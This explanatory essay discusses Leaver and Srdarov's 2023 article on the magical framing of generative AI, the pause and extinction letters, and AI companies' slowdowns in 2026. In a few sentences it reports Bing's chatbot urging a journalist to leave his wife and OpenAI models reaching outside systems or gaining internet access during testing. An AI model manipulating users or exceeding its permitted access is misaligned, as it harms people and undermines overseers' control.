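# "ChatGPT Isn't Magic": Tama Leaver and Suzanne Srdarov on the rhetoric of generative AI

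## The article, its authors and the first months of ChatGPT

*ChatGPT Isn't Magic* (2023), by Tama Leaver and Suzanne Srdarov, is an article about how companies, scientists and journalists talked about generative AI in the first six months of that year. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a written request. Its best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Leaver and Srdarov, media scholars at Curtin University in Western Australia, argue that public talk made these tools look magical, and that some of their developers added to the effect by signing letters warning of the tools' power.

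*M/C Journal*, a journal of media and culture, published the article in October 2023 (volume 26, issue 5). The Australian Research Council funded it through its Centre of Excellence for the Digital Child, which studies how children live with digital technology. That helps to explain why an article about hype ends by discussing the classroom and has "digital literacy" as one of its three keywords.

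The theme of the issue was magic. Piatti-Farnell and Nairn's (2023) editorial, *The Magic of Media and Culture*, introduced thirteen articles, most of them about stories, art and ritual, including sorcery in the television series *The Witcher*, the coronation of Charles III and curses in a Disney cartoon. Three pieces on magic and technology closed the issue, and Leaver and Srdarov's came last. In the other two, Alex Davies and Alexandra Crosby wrote about artists who borrow the techniques of stage illusion, and Sasa Miletic wrote about the magic trick as a way to understand political ideology. The editors linked Miletic's piece to the ChatGPT article because both concern technology and persuasion, which placed ChatGPT closer to stage magic than to witchcraft. Their short summary of the article covers the impenetrability of AI and the swing between utopia and dystopia, but leaves out the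 public letters and the schools.

Leaver is Professor of Internet Studies at Curtin and a chief investigator at the Digital Child centre. He published *Artificial Culture: Identity, Technology and Bodies* in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, and later co-wrote a study of Instagram, according to his biography in Curtin University's *Can ChatGPT be trusted with our kids?* (2025). Srdarov is a research fellow at Curtin who teaches media and digital cultures. Her Digital Child profile, *Dr Suzanne Srdarov*, mentions several projects on how children understand generative AI, and many hours of watching the cartoon *Bluey* for its portrayal of Australian childhood and technology.

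In a blog post from about the time the article appeared, *Some Concerns about Meta's New 'AI Experiences'* (2023), Leaver described typing ordinary requests into Instagram's new AI sticker generator. It refused "child with a gun" but accepted "child with a grenade", and several of the resulting stickers showed a child holding a gun. It drew the American flag well, but it gave the Australian flag a random number of stars and never produced the correct flag for "the Aboriginal flag". Earlier in 2023, Leaver had also written against the ban on ChatGPT in Western Australia's state schools.

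Leaver and Srdarov have continued to work on the subject together. They published a second article in *M/C Journal* in 2024, on the glitches of generative AI. *Generative AI and children's digital futures* (2025) sets out research questions about children, and a June 2025 report describes nine challenges that the tools raise for children in Australia. Introducing that report on its page *Artificial intelligence and young children*, the Digital Child centre says that the models make errors "because there is no understanding, no intelligence". The 2023 abstract is more guarded, describing claims that AI has become sentient or generally intelligent as science fiction "for now at least".

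### What ChatGPT is and how fast it spread

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could follow the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

A model with only this training continues a text but does not reliably answer a question. OpenAI therefore trained it further and described the procedure in its launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which scores replies, and adjusted the chatbot towards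 replies with high scores. The company repeated this several times.

One of OpenAI's examples shows the result. When asked to tell about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, an earlier model answered as if this had happened and wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506, but then described a hypothetical visit anyway.

OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT was sober, although the product soon had a reputation for magic. The company presented it as a free "research preview" and listed its faults. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or nonsensical, it could fail on one phrasing of a question and succeed on another, and it was wordy. OpenAI said the first fault was hard to fix because one stage of training had no source of truth to check answers against, and because a model trained to be more cautious would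 decline questions it could answer correctly.

OpenAI's list of faults supports the conclusion that the ChatGPT of 2022 could be fluent and wrong at once, and that its users had no easy way to tell when it was wrong. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how chatbots came to be hyped, goes further, arguing that because an LLM only predicts sequences of tokens, everything it writes is fiction and it has no grasp of meaning. The claim about fiction is hasty, because predicting text well often requires getting the facts right, and knowing how a model produces text is not enough to determine how often that text is true.

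ChatGPT reached one million users in about five days, Fortune (2023) reported. People often compare this with the two and a half months Instagram took to reach a million downloads and the three and a half years Netflix took, as does *A Year's a Long Time in Generative AI*, a review of ChatGPT's first year. The comparison somewhat favours ChatGPT, because trying a free website takes less commitment than paying for Netflix. By the end of December 2022, ChatGPT had 57 million users, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023).

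The Swiss bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Hu (2023) wrote in the Reuters report *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* that TikTok had needed about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. The 100 million was an outside estimate, but later growth has made the exact figure unimportant. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. CTV News reported that OpenAI announced more than one billion active users a year later.

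Prominent people reacted to the launch with dramatic statements, many of which Bareis collected. Elon Musk called ChatGPT "scary good" and thought "dangerously strong AI" was not far off, while Bill Gates compared AI to mobile phones and the internet. In February 2023 the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Leaver and Srdarov studied public talk from this period.

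### Hype and critical AI studies

Hype here means exaggerated expectations about a technology, spread by promoters, media and audiences together. In 2012, the communication scholar Devon Powers defined it more narrowly as "a state of anticipation" that builds up as promotion circulates and ends in "a crisis of value", in which people come to doubt the worth of what was promoted.

Bareis adapts this definition in two ways. He gives more weight to emotion, arguing that promoters stage hopes and fears and that the audience becomes a collaborator when it passes them on. He also doubts that hype must end in a loss of value, because someone always profits, even when the hype fades. He defines hype as a social dynamic in which people stage and circulate an opportunistically exaggerated and implausible promise of some attractive gain in value. Promoters need not lie to do this. Bareis borrows the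 philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker does not care whether a statement is true.

Under Powers's definition, a well-founded forecast could count as hype if it was promoted enough and a crisis followed. Bareis's definition requires hype to be implausible, so anyone who uses it to call a forecast hype needs to argue that the forecast is implausible. Pointing to excitement, repetition or profit is not enough. This matters most for talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, because Leaver and Srdarov count its supposed nearness as a myth.

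Their article belongs to critical AI studies, the research in the humanities and social sciences on the power, labour, language and institutions behind AI. Work in this field often examines the words used to describe AI. *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI*, for example, argues that terms like "learning" and "hallucination" encourage people to mistake plausible text for inner thought, and so shape which policies seem reasonable. It traces the habit back to the Turing test, the 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Other work is historical. Bareis cites research by Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore, who found that grand narratives about AI came from the experts themselves, from the early 1950s on, rather than from an uninformed public.

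### The argument in six steps

This account of the argument rests on the article's abstract and on the editorial. In outline, Leaver and Srdarov reason as follows.

1. Many people experience generative AI as basically magical, in a sense the authors introduce with Arthur C. Clarke's remark about advanced technology and magic. Its workings seem impenetrable and its existence seems able to change the world. The technology and the media hype produce this impression together. Early news stories, for instance, took the speed of ChatGPT's writing as evidence of creativity and intelligence.
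2. The impression runs ahead of the facts. Sentient or generally intelligent AI remains science fiction for now, yet technology companies, scientists and others suggest that something far smarter is just around the corner.
3. Makers of generative AI feed this belief even when they seem to resist it. Some of them signed public letters that ostensibly asked for a temporary halt to development, and the letters strengthened the myth that present tools are an early form of superintelligent machines.
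4. Over the first six months of 2023, public talk therefore cast generative AI as either utopian or dystopian. It always seemed magical and never banal. The authors follow this through early responses that range from Australian schools to Hollywood picket lines.
5. Attention to the two extremes displaces more grounded and immediate challenges, which need answers urgently. Here the authors side with critics who had already made the point.
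6. Schools and educators can help to correct the picture. If students test, examine, scrutinise and play with generative AI, they will understand it in a more grounded way, and they will be better prepared for working and cultural lives in which these tools have a place.

The first four steps describe how people talked. The fifth is a causal claim about attention. The sixth is a recommendation that could be sound even if the fifth were false, since there are reasons to teach children about a tool they will use, regardless of how newspapers cover it.

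The article is an interpretive essay on public rhetoric. Leaver and Srdarov "look at some initial responses" and critique them; the abstract mentions no sample of coverage, coding scheme or counts. Bareis, who cites the article and builds on it, worked with a more defined body of material. He gathered the websites of six chatbots, public statements by seventeen technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles published between November 2022 and August 2024, and coded them for metaphors, motifs and narratives. But he too was interpreting the material rather than measuring it. He used a single newspaper and selected articles that focused on what chatbots could do, where one would expect the most excitement.

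Neither study can show what share of the coverage was utopian, dystopian or dull. "Never banal" is best read as a judgement about the dominant tone, because a single dull news story would disprove it as a literal claim about all coverage. Hu's Reuters report is almost such a story, since it follows the record-breaking user numbers with details of a $20 monthly subscription and the cost of computing.

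## What it means to call ChatGPT magic

Leaver and Srdarov begin with the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's line that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". The marketing scholars Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, cite it from *Science*, where it appeared in 1968 under the title "Clarke's Third Law on UFO's". The 1968 title suggests an observer who meets a machine from a civilisation far ahead of their own. The law does not imply that anything that looks like magic must be advanced. A card trick, for example, can look like magic without any advanced technology.

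Leaver and Srdarov write that the workings of generative AI "seem impenetrable" and that it could "ostensibly" change the world, which places the magic in how people see the technology. Magical framing, in this sense, means presenting a technology as impenetrable and world-changing, so that people regard it with awe more than they examine it.

Explanation can make a technology less impenetrable, but the other half of that definition, the promise to change the world, is a forecast that may be right. Chess (2026), in *Conjuring a Magical Medium*, notes that telegraphy, photography, radio, film and television often emerged together with occult beliefs. Several did change the world, so magical talk about a technology isn't evidence that it is weak. Lupetti and Murray-Rust (2024) say AI attracts even more of this talk because computers now do things that people once thought only humans could do,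 such as hold a conversation.

Calling ChatGPT magic can also mix up three claims: that users cannot see how it works, that nobody can fully explain it, and that its makers gain from the mystery. Users cannot see how it works partly because few have learned about language models, which teaching can change, and partly because companies keep secrets. In *Generative AI Glitches*, Srdarov and Leaver (2024) complain that outsiders can only guess which data went into the tools and how much weight each part carries. A company could publish that information, but it could not publish a full scientific explanation of how the model works, because it does not have one.

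A company can profit from keeping a product mysterious even when its own staff understand it, as a soft-drink company can with a secret recipe. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) argues that obscurity lets AI developers claim both that they have built something very powerful and that they are not responsible for it. *Making and unmaking AI metaphors and magic*, a post on the blog Making Science Public, describes the wands and sparkles that decorate AI products as part of a deliberate corporate strategy.

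### Enchantment, conjuring and responsibility

The idea of enchanted determinism is older than ChatGPT. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) use the term for talk that presents AI as both beyond explanation and reliably accurate. They write about deep learning, which trains many-layered networks to find patterns in data and also underlies ChatGPT. They start from the sociologist Max Weber, who held that modern people believe there are no mysterious forces and that they can, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning is calculation, yet experts and journalists describe it as mysterious.

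One of their examples is AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that astonished him. A *Wired* reporter called the move beautiful and wrote of the machine's "rather mysterious talents". Campolo and Crawford answer that AlphaGo had trained on a massive set of past games and was doing mathematical optimisation. This is true, but it does not explain why the move was good. They also write that the program analysed "every possible move", which cannot be literally true of whole lines of play, because Go has too many for any computer to examine.

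Campolo and Crawford's more troubling example, from social life, is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University used a neural network to infer sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. Wang and Kosinski reported 81% accuracy for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. They had difficulty explaining the result and suggested that faces contain information the human brain cannot perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures took the place of an explanation and drew attention away from whether anyone should judge sexuality from faces. Claims that a system perceives what people cannot also let its makers excuse themselves with "how could we have known?" when something goes wrong.

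Campolo and Crawford distinguish enchanted determinism from ordinary hype, which hides a technology's shortcomings. Enchanted determinism occurs when a system succeeds, at least by its engineers' own measures. The concept therefore only partly fits ChatGPT, since OpenAI warned at launch that the chatbot gave plausible but wrong answers. Magic in Leaver and Srdarov's sense does not require accuracy, so the term can apply even to an unreliable chatbot.

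Nagy and Neff (2024), in *Conjuring algorithms*, compare the technology industry to a stage magician. Their term "conjuration of algorithms" describes how companies use the language of magic to shape how people see algorithms. Nagy and Neff apply three principles of stage magic to OpenAI's discussion of ChatGPT, and argue that the industry's vivid and overly positive stories make it harder for critics to draw attention to real harms. Leaver and Srdarov attribute more of the magic to the media than Nagy and Neff do, and they count frightening stories as part of it.

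The comparison with a magician also implies intent, because a magician knows how the trick works and hides it. This fits the undisclosed training data better than it fits the science, which the developers don't fully understand. OpenAI also opened with a list of its product's faults, which a magician would be unlikely to do.

In *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) extend the argument to law and colonial history. They argue that claims of magic help developers avoid legal or moral responsibility, because harm from a magical technology looks uncontrollable and inevitable. They also ask why an industry would want this label for itself, when colonial powers accused people and communities of magic to justify repression and the taking of land. They answer that in both cases, talk of magic hides how those in power treat the people and land they depend on.

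This makes magical framing a much more serious matter than misleading publicity, but its legal effect depends on which law applies. A company accused of negligence can argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Where producers are strictly liable for defective products, the injured person does not have to prove negligence, so claiming that the product is mysterious is a much weaker defence.

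### Does it matter if people find AI magical?

Tully and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They studied how AI literacy, or what people actually know about AI, relates to their willingness to use it. Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more willing to use it. When the researchers surveyed 36 executives at a European insurance company, all of them said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

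Seven studies mostly found the opposite. In all but the first, participants took a multiple-choice test of 25 or 17 questions. The last column shows how much willingness changed with each additional correct answer.

| Study | Participants | Measure of willingness | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Share of the public with favourable views of AI products | Lower in countries with more AI expertise |
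| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 people, representative of the US | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
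| 7 | 1,006 consumers | Preferring AI to a human for ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

These are modest effects. In Study 4, someone with ten more correct answers would score about one point lower on the seven-point scale.

Studies 4 and 5 also measured how magical AI seemed to participants, by asking how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People who knew less about AI agreed more, and in Study 5 they also reported more awe. But they thought AI was less capable and feared it more, so their greater openness to AI did not come from greater trust in its abilities.

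Tully and colleagues conclude that perceived magic explains the link between low literacy and willingness. This is too strong for Study 4, where magic accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 of the 0.10 points, leaving most of the link unexplained. In Study 5 the path through magic and awe was about as large as the whole link, but the measures overlap. One of the four statements used to measure openness to AI was that it will "profoundly change my daily life", and a belief in world-changing effects is half of what Leaver and Srdarov mean by magic.

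None of the studies taught people about AI to see whether it then seemed less magical. Tully and colleagues measured participants' existing AI literacy, because raising it takes time and motivation. Only Study 7 assigned people at random, to consider one of two types of task. Less knowledgeable participants were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, while more knowledgeable participants were keener on it for tasks such as checking a news outlet's facts. This fits the theory that a machine seems magical when it appears to have human qualities, though the study did not measure whether participants saw AI as magical.

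Tully and colleagues suggest that marketing to people with low AI literacy may benefit from "an aura of magic", though they warn against exploiting these customers. In an earlier version of the abstract, which Longoni deposited at Bocconi University, they wrote that maintaining this aura "could be beneficial for adoption". The American Marketing Association, in *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), adds that stressing magic may lead consumers to overestimate AI.

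The findings make it plausible that AI makers can benefit when their products seem mysterious. They show little about where that sense of mystery comes from, because no study exposed people to hype and measured how their views changed.

Magical thinking may also affect the people who design AI products. Lupetti and Murray-Rust analysed 52 student design projects at TU Delft in the Netherlands and sorted them by whether they made AI seem more or less magical. Most made it seem more magical. According to a summary by Making Science Public, students who presented AI as a supernatural being tended to engage less with the technology and relied on storytelling or on simulating the machine's behaviour. It is unclear which caused which, since students may have chosen the supernatural approach because they knew little about AI.

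Some critics of AI doubt that much would change if people stopped seeing it as magic. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* argues that AI is a series of political projects, and that hardly any of its problems would disappear with the hype. One example is propaganda, which AI can produce in bulk whether or not anyone finds AI wonderful. The marketing studies are also limited because they concern people who choose whether to use AI, while an employer or a government can impose it on people who feel no awe.

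### The part of the mystery that is real

The claim that ChatGPT isn't magic is hardest to defend against remarks by people who build such systems. In an interview published in 2018, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called deep learning "still a kind of magic", because nobody knew why it worked so well on images and speech. François Chollet, then at Google, described the field's improvised methods as "folklore and magic spells", and his colleague Ali Rahimi compared them to alchemy. Campolo and Crawford, who collected these remarks, took them as a sign that enchantment is more than marketing.

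Developers can inspect every number in a model and every calculation it performs, but they can't fully explain, in terms a person can follow, why those numbers together produce one answer and not another. They also lack a complete theory of why training works as well as it does. This gap in understanding has practical consequences. In one well-known experiment, researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that a person would see no difference, and an image recognition system then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence.

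Interpretability research tries to fill the gap. Some methods highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the output, while others produce images of what a part of the network responds to. Campolo and Crawford, writing before ChatGPT, noted that the features that matter most mathematically may mean nothing to a human, and that researchers had not agreed on what counts as an explanation. The tools have improved since then, but they still leave much of a large model's behaviour unexplained. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) makes a similar point against the view that AI is a normal technology like electricity or the internet, calling AI "far more unknowable".

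So some of the mystery is real. The best reply is that admitting a scientific unknown is different from making a sales pitch. When Russell called deep learning a kind of magic, he was saying what researchers did not know, which naturally calls for more research and testing. Someone selling the technology uses the same ignorance to suggest power, but an answer isn't wise, or even correct, just because nobody can explain it.

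People can examine a technology without fully understanding how it works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without that understanding, and learned from careful observation which doses were safe. People can likewise test an AI system for errors, compare it with alternatives and hold its maker responsible for what it does.

This reply saves Leaver and Srdarov's argument but rules out an easier version of it, that AI is "just maths" or "just statistics". Those descriptions are correct about what AI is made of but don't explain its behaviour. Leaver and Srdarov avoid that mistake in their abstract by writing only that the workings *seem* impenetrable to many people, which leaves open how much of that impression is accurate.

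### From magic to glitches

In their second article in *M/C Journal*, Srdarov and Leaver put the idea of examination into practice. They accept that generative AI is a black box to its users, who see the inputs and outputs but not the process between. So they vary the inputs and study the outputs, much as Leaver had done on a small scale with Instagram's stickers.

In early 2024, Leaver and Srdarov gave 55 prompts to six popular image tools, asking for pictures of children, families, Australians and Aboriginal Australians. They kept the default settings, including the number of images each tool produced. Five tools produced pictures: Midjourney, Adobe Firefly, DreamStudio, DALL-E 3 and Meta's AI. The sixth, Google's Gemini, was not generating images of people at the time, after bad publicity about inaccurate images. The other tools produced just over 800 images, which showed a clear tendency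 towards white, middle-class, heterosexual families.

That is about three images for each combination of prompt and tool, which is too few to estimate how often a given tool makes a given mistake but enough to reveal a strong general tendency. The method also cannot separate the possible causes. A run of white families might come from the training data, the way a company adjusted its model, or both, and outsiders cannot check while companies keep that information private.

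In *The Artificial*, the editorial of that issue, Nairn and Piatti-Farnell (2024) explain that Srdarov and Leaver treat glitches, such as nonsensical images and refusals, as opportunities to question fixed ideas about identity, gender and culture. A strange picture of a family can make a viewer notice what they had expected a family to look like. But the viewer has to do the questioning, and another viewer might simply laugh or try again.

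Glitches are useful for countering awe, because a tool that fails absurdly is hard to see as magical. But image generators have improved since early 2024, and a critic who relies on visible blunders will have fewer to cite with each new model. The stereotyped families are a more lasting problem, because a technically flawless picture can repeat a stereotype as easily as a botched one, and viewers are less likely to examine it closely.

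## The charge of hypocrisy against AI makers who call for a pause

Leaver and Srdarov put "hypocrisy" in their title and direct the charge at "the same people creating generative AI" who also sign public letters about its dangers. The full charge is that these people ask for a halt but keep building, and that their letters promote their products by describing today's tools as an early form of superintelligence, which makes the tools look powerful. The abstract mentions only the signing and the description, so readers have to infer the rest.

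Hypocrisy can mean inconsistency between words and actions, or it can mean insincerity. A smoker who tells her children never to start is inconsistent, but she may be sincere. A critic can show inconsistency by comparing what people said with what they did, but showing insincerity also requires evidence of what they believed.

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published its pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also said it did not want a pause on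 AI development in general. By 5 May it had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May. It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request for a halt. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

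The table compares the heads of five companies, using each organisation's list of prominent signatories.

| Company head in 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI | No | Yes |
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI | Yes | Yes |

A fake signature from Altman appeared on the pause letter for a while. The signatures of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, were also fake, as the columnist Thompson Davy (2023) recounted. The Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatories of its own statement by email or in person, and noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leaders from Meta had signed.

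The first part of the charge therefore does not apply to the heads of the three leading laboratories, who ignored the pause but had never called for it. It fits Musk best, since he founded an AI company, xAI, in the year he signed. It also fits Mostaque, whom Kahn (2023) named in Fortune among the early signatories, although Stability AI was known for an image generator and the pause would mainly have restricted its larger rivals. A few research scientists at DeepMind also signed, but they were publicly asking their own employer to stop, which is closer to dissent than to hypocrisy.

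Altman, Hassabis and Amodei still have something to explain. They warned that AI might cause human extinction and went on building it.

### Did the letters promote the product?

Readers of the pause letter could come away thinking that GPT-4 is an early superintelligence, though the letter never calls it one. The institute wrote that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", then asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". For the claim about current systems, it cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder. The institute was asking OpenAI to stop, yet it had taken its view of GPT-4 from the companies selling it. This is good evidence for Leaver and Srdarov's reading.

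Critics noticed the effect within days. The linguist Emily Bender called the letter "just dripping with AI hype", the Mail & Guardian reported. The institute had cited a paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru and others, and Gebru objected that the paper warned against such inflated claims. Bender thought the risks came from the concentration of power in human hands, not from AI being "too powerful". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts were unhappy about the use of their work, and that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that the letter helped the companies it was meant to restrain. Some opponents quoted in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* thought it favoured those companies "inadvertently or otherwise", which allows that a letter can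 promote a product without anyone intending it.

Bareis gives this idea its fullest treatment. He identified four building blocks of the chatbot hype:

- **Strategic ignorance.** Companies presented language models as sources of knowledge. OpenAI's landing page offered "Ask me anything!"
- **The weird and eerie.** Users and journalists panicked over uncanny behaviour, such as the Bing chatbot's declaration of love.
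- **The battle.** The press staged a contest between technology giants. Bareis found that the newspaper pushed this image harder than the executives did, and Google's Sundar Pichai told it that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.
- **Crossing the line of the normal.** Prominent people spoke of AI as an apocalypse or as an almost religious calling.

Bareis places both letters in the last block and treats the pause letter as the peak of the frenzy. The warnings spread as far as the European Parliament, where Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement's wording that September. But Bareis acknowledges that he did not examine investment or share prices, so he cannot show that the letters earned the companies anything. His seventeen "prominent tech figures" also include people with no chatbot to sell, such as Bengio.

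His advice on countering hype is harder to accept. He recommends ignoring the people who spread it, or attacking their standing to speak, because debating whether their claims are plausible gives them more attention. But implausibility is part of his own definition of hype, and a speaker's wealth or job doesn't determine whether a warning is plausible.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits. A locksmith who warns neighbours about a run of burglaries will sell more locks, but they should still check whether the burglaries happened.

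Many signatories of the pause letter had nothing to sell. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. They report that almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and that a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Others wanted to alert regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful.

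The group was small and self-selected, its members described their own motives, and none of them were leaders of the large laboratories. Even so, their replies support the word "ostensibly" in Leaver and Srdarov's abstract, because for many signatories the halt was a pretext for getting governments' attention. But that would be an odd goal for people acting on behalf of an industry that would rather avoid regulation.

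### Wanting everyone to stop but refusing to stop alone

One of those interviewed, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies did not trust each other to keep to it. A company that distrusts its competitors in this way might sincerely want a general pause and still carry on.

Suppose two firms share a market worth 10. If both pause or both build, each gets 5. If only one builds, it gets all 10. But each firm that builds creates a danger that costs each firm 3 in expected losses.

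| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −3, B gets 7 |
| **A builds** | A gets 7, B gets −3 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

A does better by building whether B pauses (7 against 5) or builds (−1 against −3). B faces the same choice, so both build and each ends up with −1, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if they both paused. A firm in this position can sincerely call for a pause while it continues to build.

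The defence holds only if the danger is small enough. Suppose each firm that builds imposes an expected loss of *h* on both firms. If B pauses, A gets 10 − *h* from building and 5 from pausing. If B builds, A gets 5 − 2*h* from building and −*h* from pausing. In both cases, building is better for A only when *h* is below 5. Above that, a firm should pause whatever its rival does.

AI makers who warn of extinction presumably have a large loss in mind, so distrust of rivals isn't enough to excuse building AI themselves. They also have to argue that their own participation adds little to the danger, or reduces it. Amodei (2026) makes this argument for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that refusing to build would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, whereas a careful company can get its competitors to compete on safety. The argument is coherent,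 but every laboratory can claim to be more careful than its competitors, and those claims cannot all be true.

A cynical firm might instead believe there is no danger and expect to win 7 of the 10 if both firms keep building. It would gain from calling for a pause if its rival were naive enough to obey. From the outside it looks like the worried firm, since both sign and both build. But if someone offered a binding pause with inspections, the worried firm would accept, because 5 is better than −1, and the cynical firm would refuse, because 7 is better than 5.

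California came closest to such an offer in 2024, with a bill on safety testing and legal liability rather than a pause. The Center for AI Safety helped draft it. Large technology companies lobbied against it, as Bareis recounts, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI also opposed it, a year after Altman signed the Center's statement, and said such rules should be federal. A company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill, but this episode is better evidence of hypocrisy than either letter.

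### What the companies did in 2026

Bareis observes that no company paused its AI development after the letters of 2023. OpenAI paused its development twice in 2026. In August it halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might cross the company's highest threshold for cyberattack skills. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety.

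The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

Pausing alone is the losing move in the two-firm example, so these pauses are evidence, though weak, against the view that OpenAI's warnings are only advertising. Each lasted about two weeks or less, and both followed security failures that would have worried even a company with no opinion about superintelligence. The claim that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" comes from OpenAI itself.

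The leaders' public statements have also moved closer to what the pause letter asked for. Amodei, who was not among its prominent signatories in 2023, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk welcomed the proposal, and that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could benefit from a slowdown that preserved its lead. But Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, because his main objection, that the industry should not police itself, holds even if every executive is sincere.

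On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". These positions are compatible if the limit is above present models, but Altman and Brockman did not say where it would be. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal was therefore not yet the kind of binding offer that could distinguish a worried firm from a cynical one.

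OpenAI did give something away when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He acknowledged that competitors could now see the company's position more clearly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting this real disadvantage.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's equivalent figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan saw drawbacks in using the measure as a limit. It omits reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, so a laboratory could stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable. A company could raise this objection either to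 make a limit work or to delay it. Whether the two laboratories accept a limit with outside checks will be better evidence of their intentions than anything either has written.

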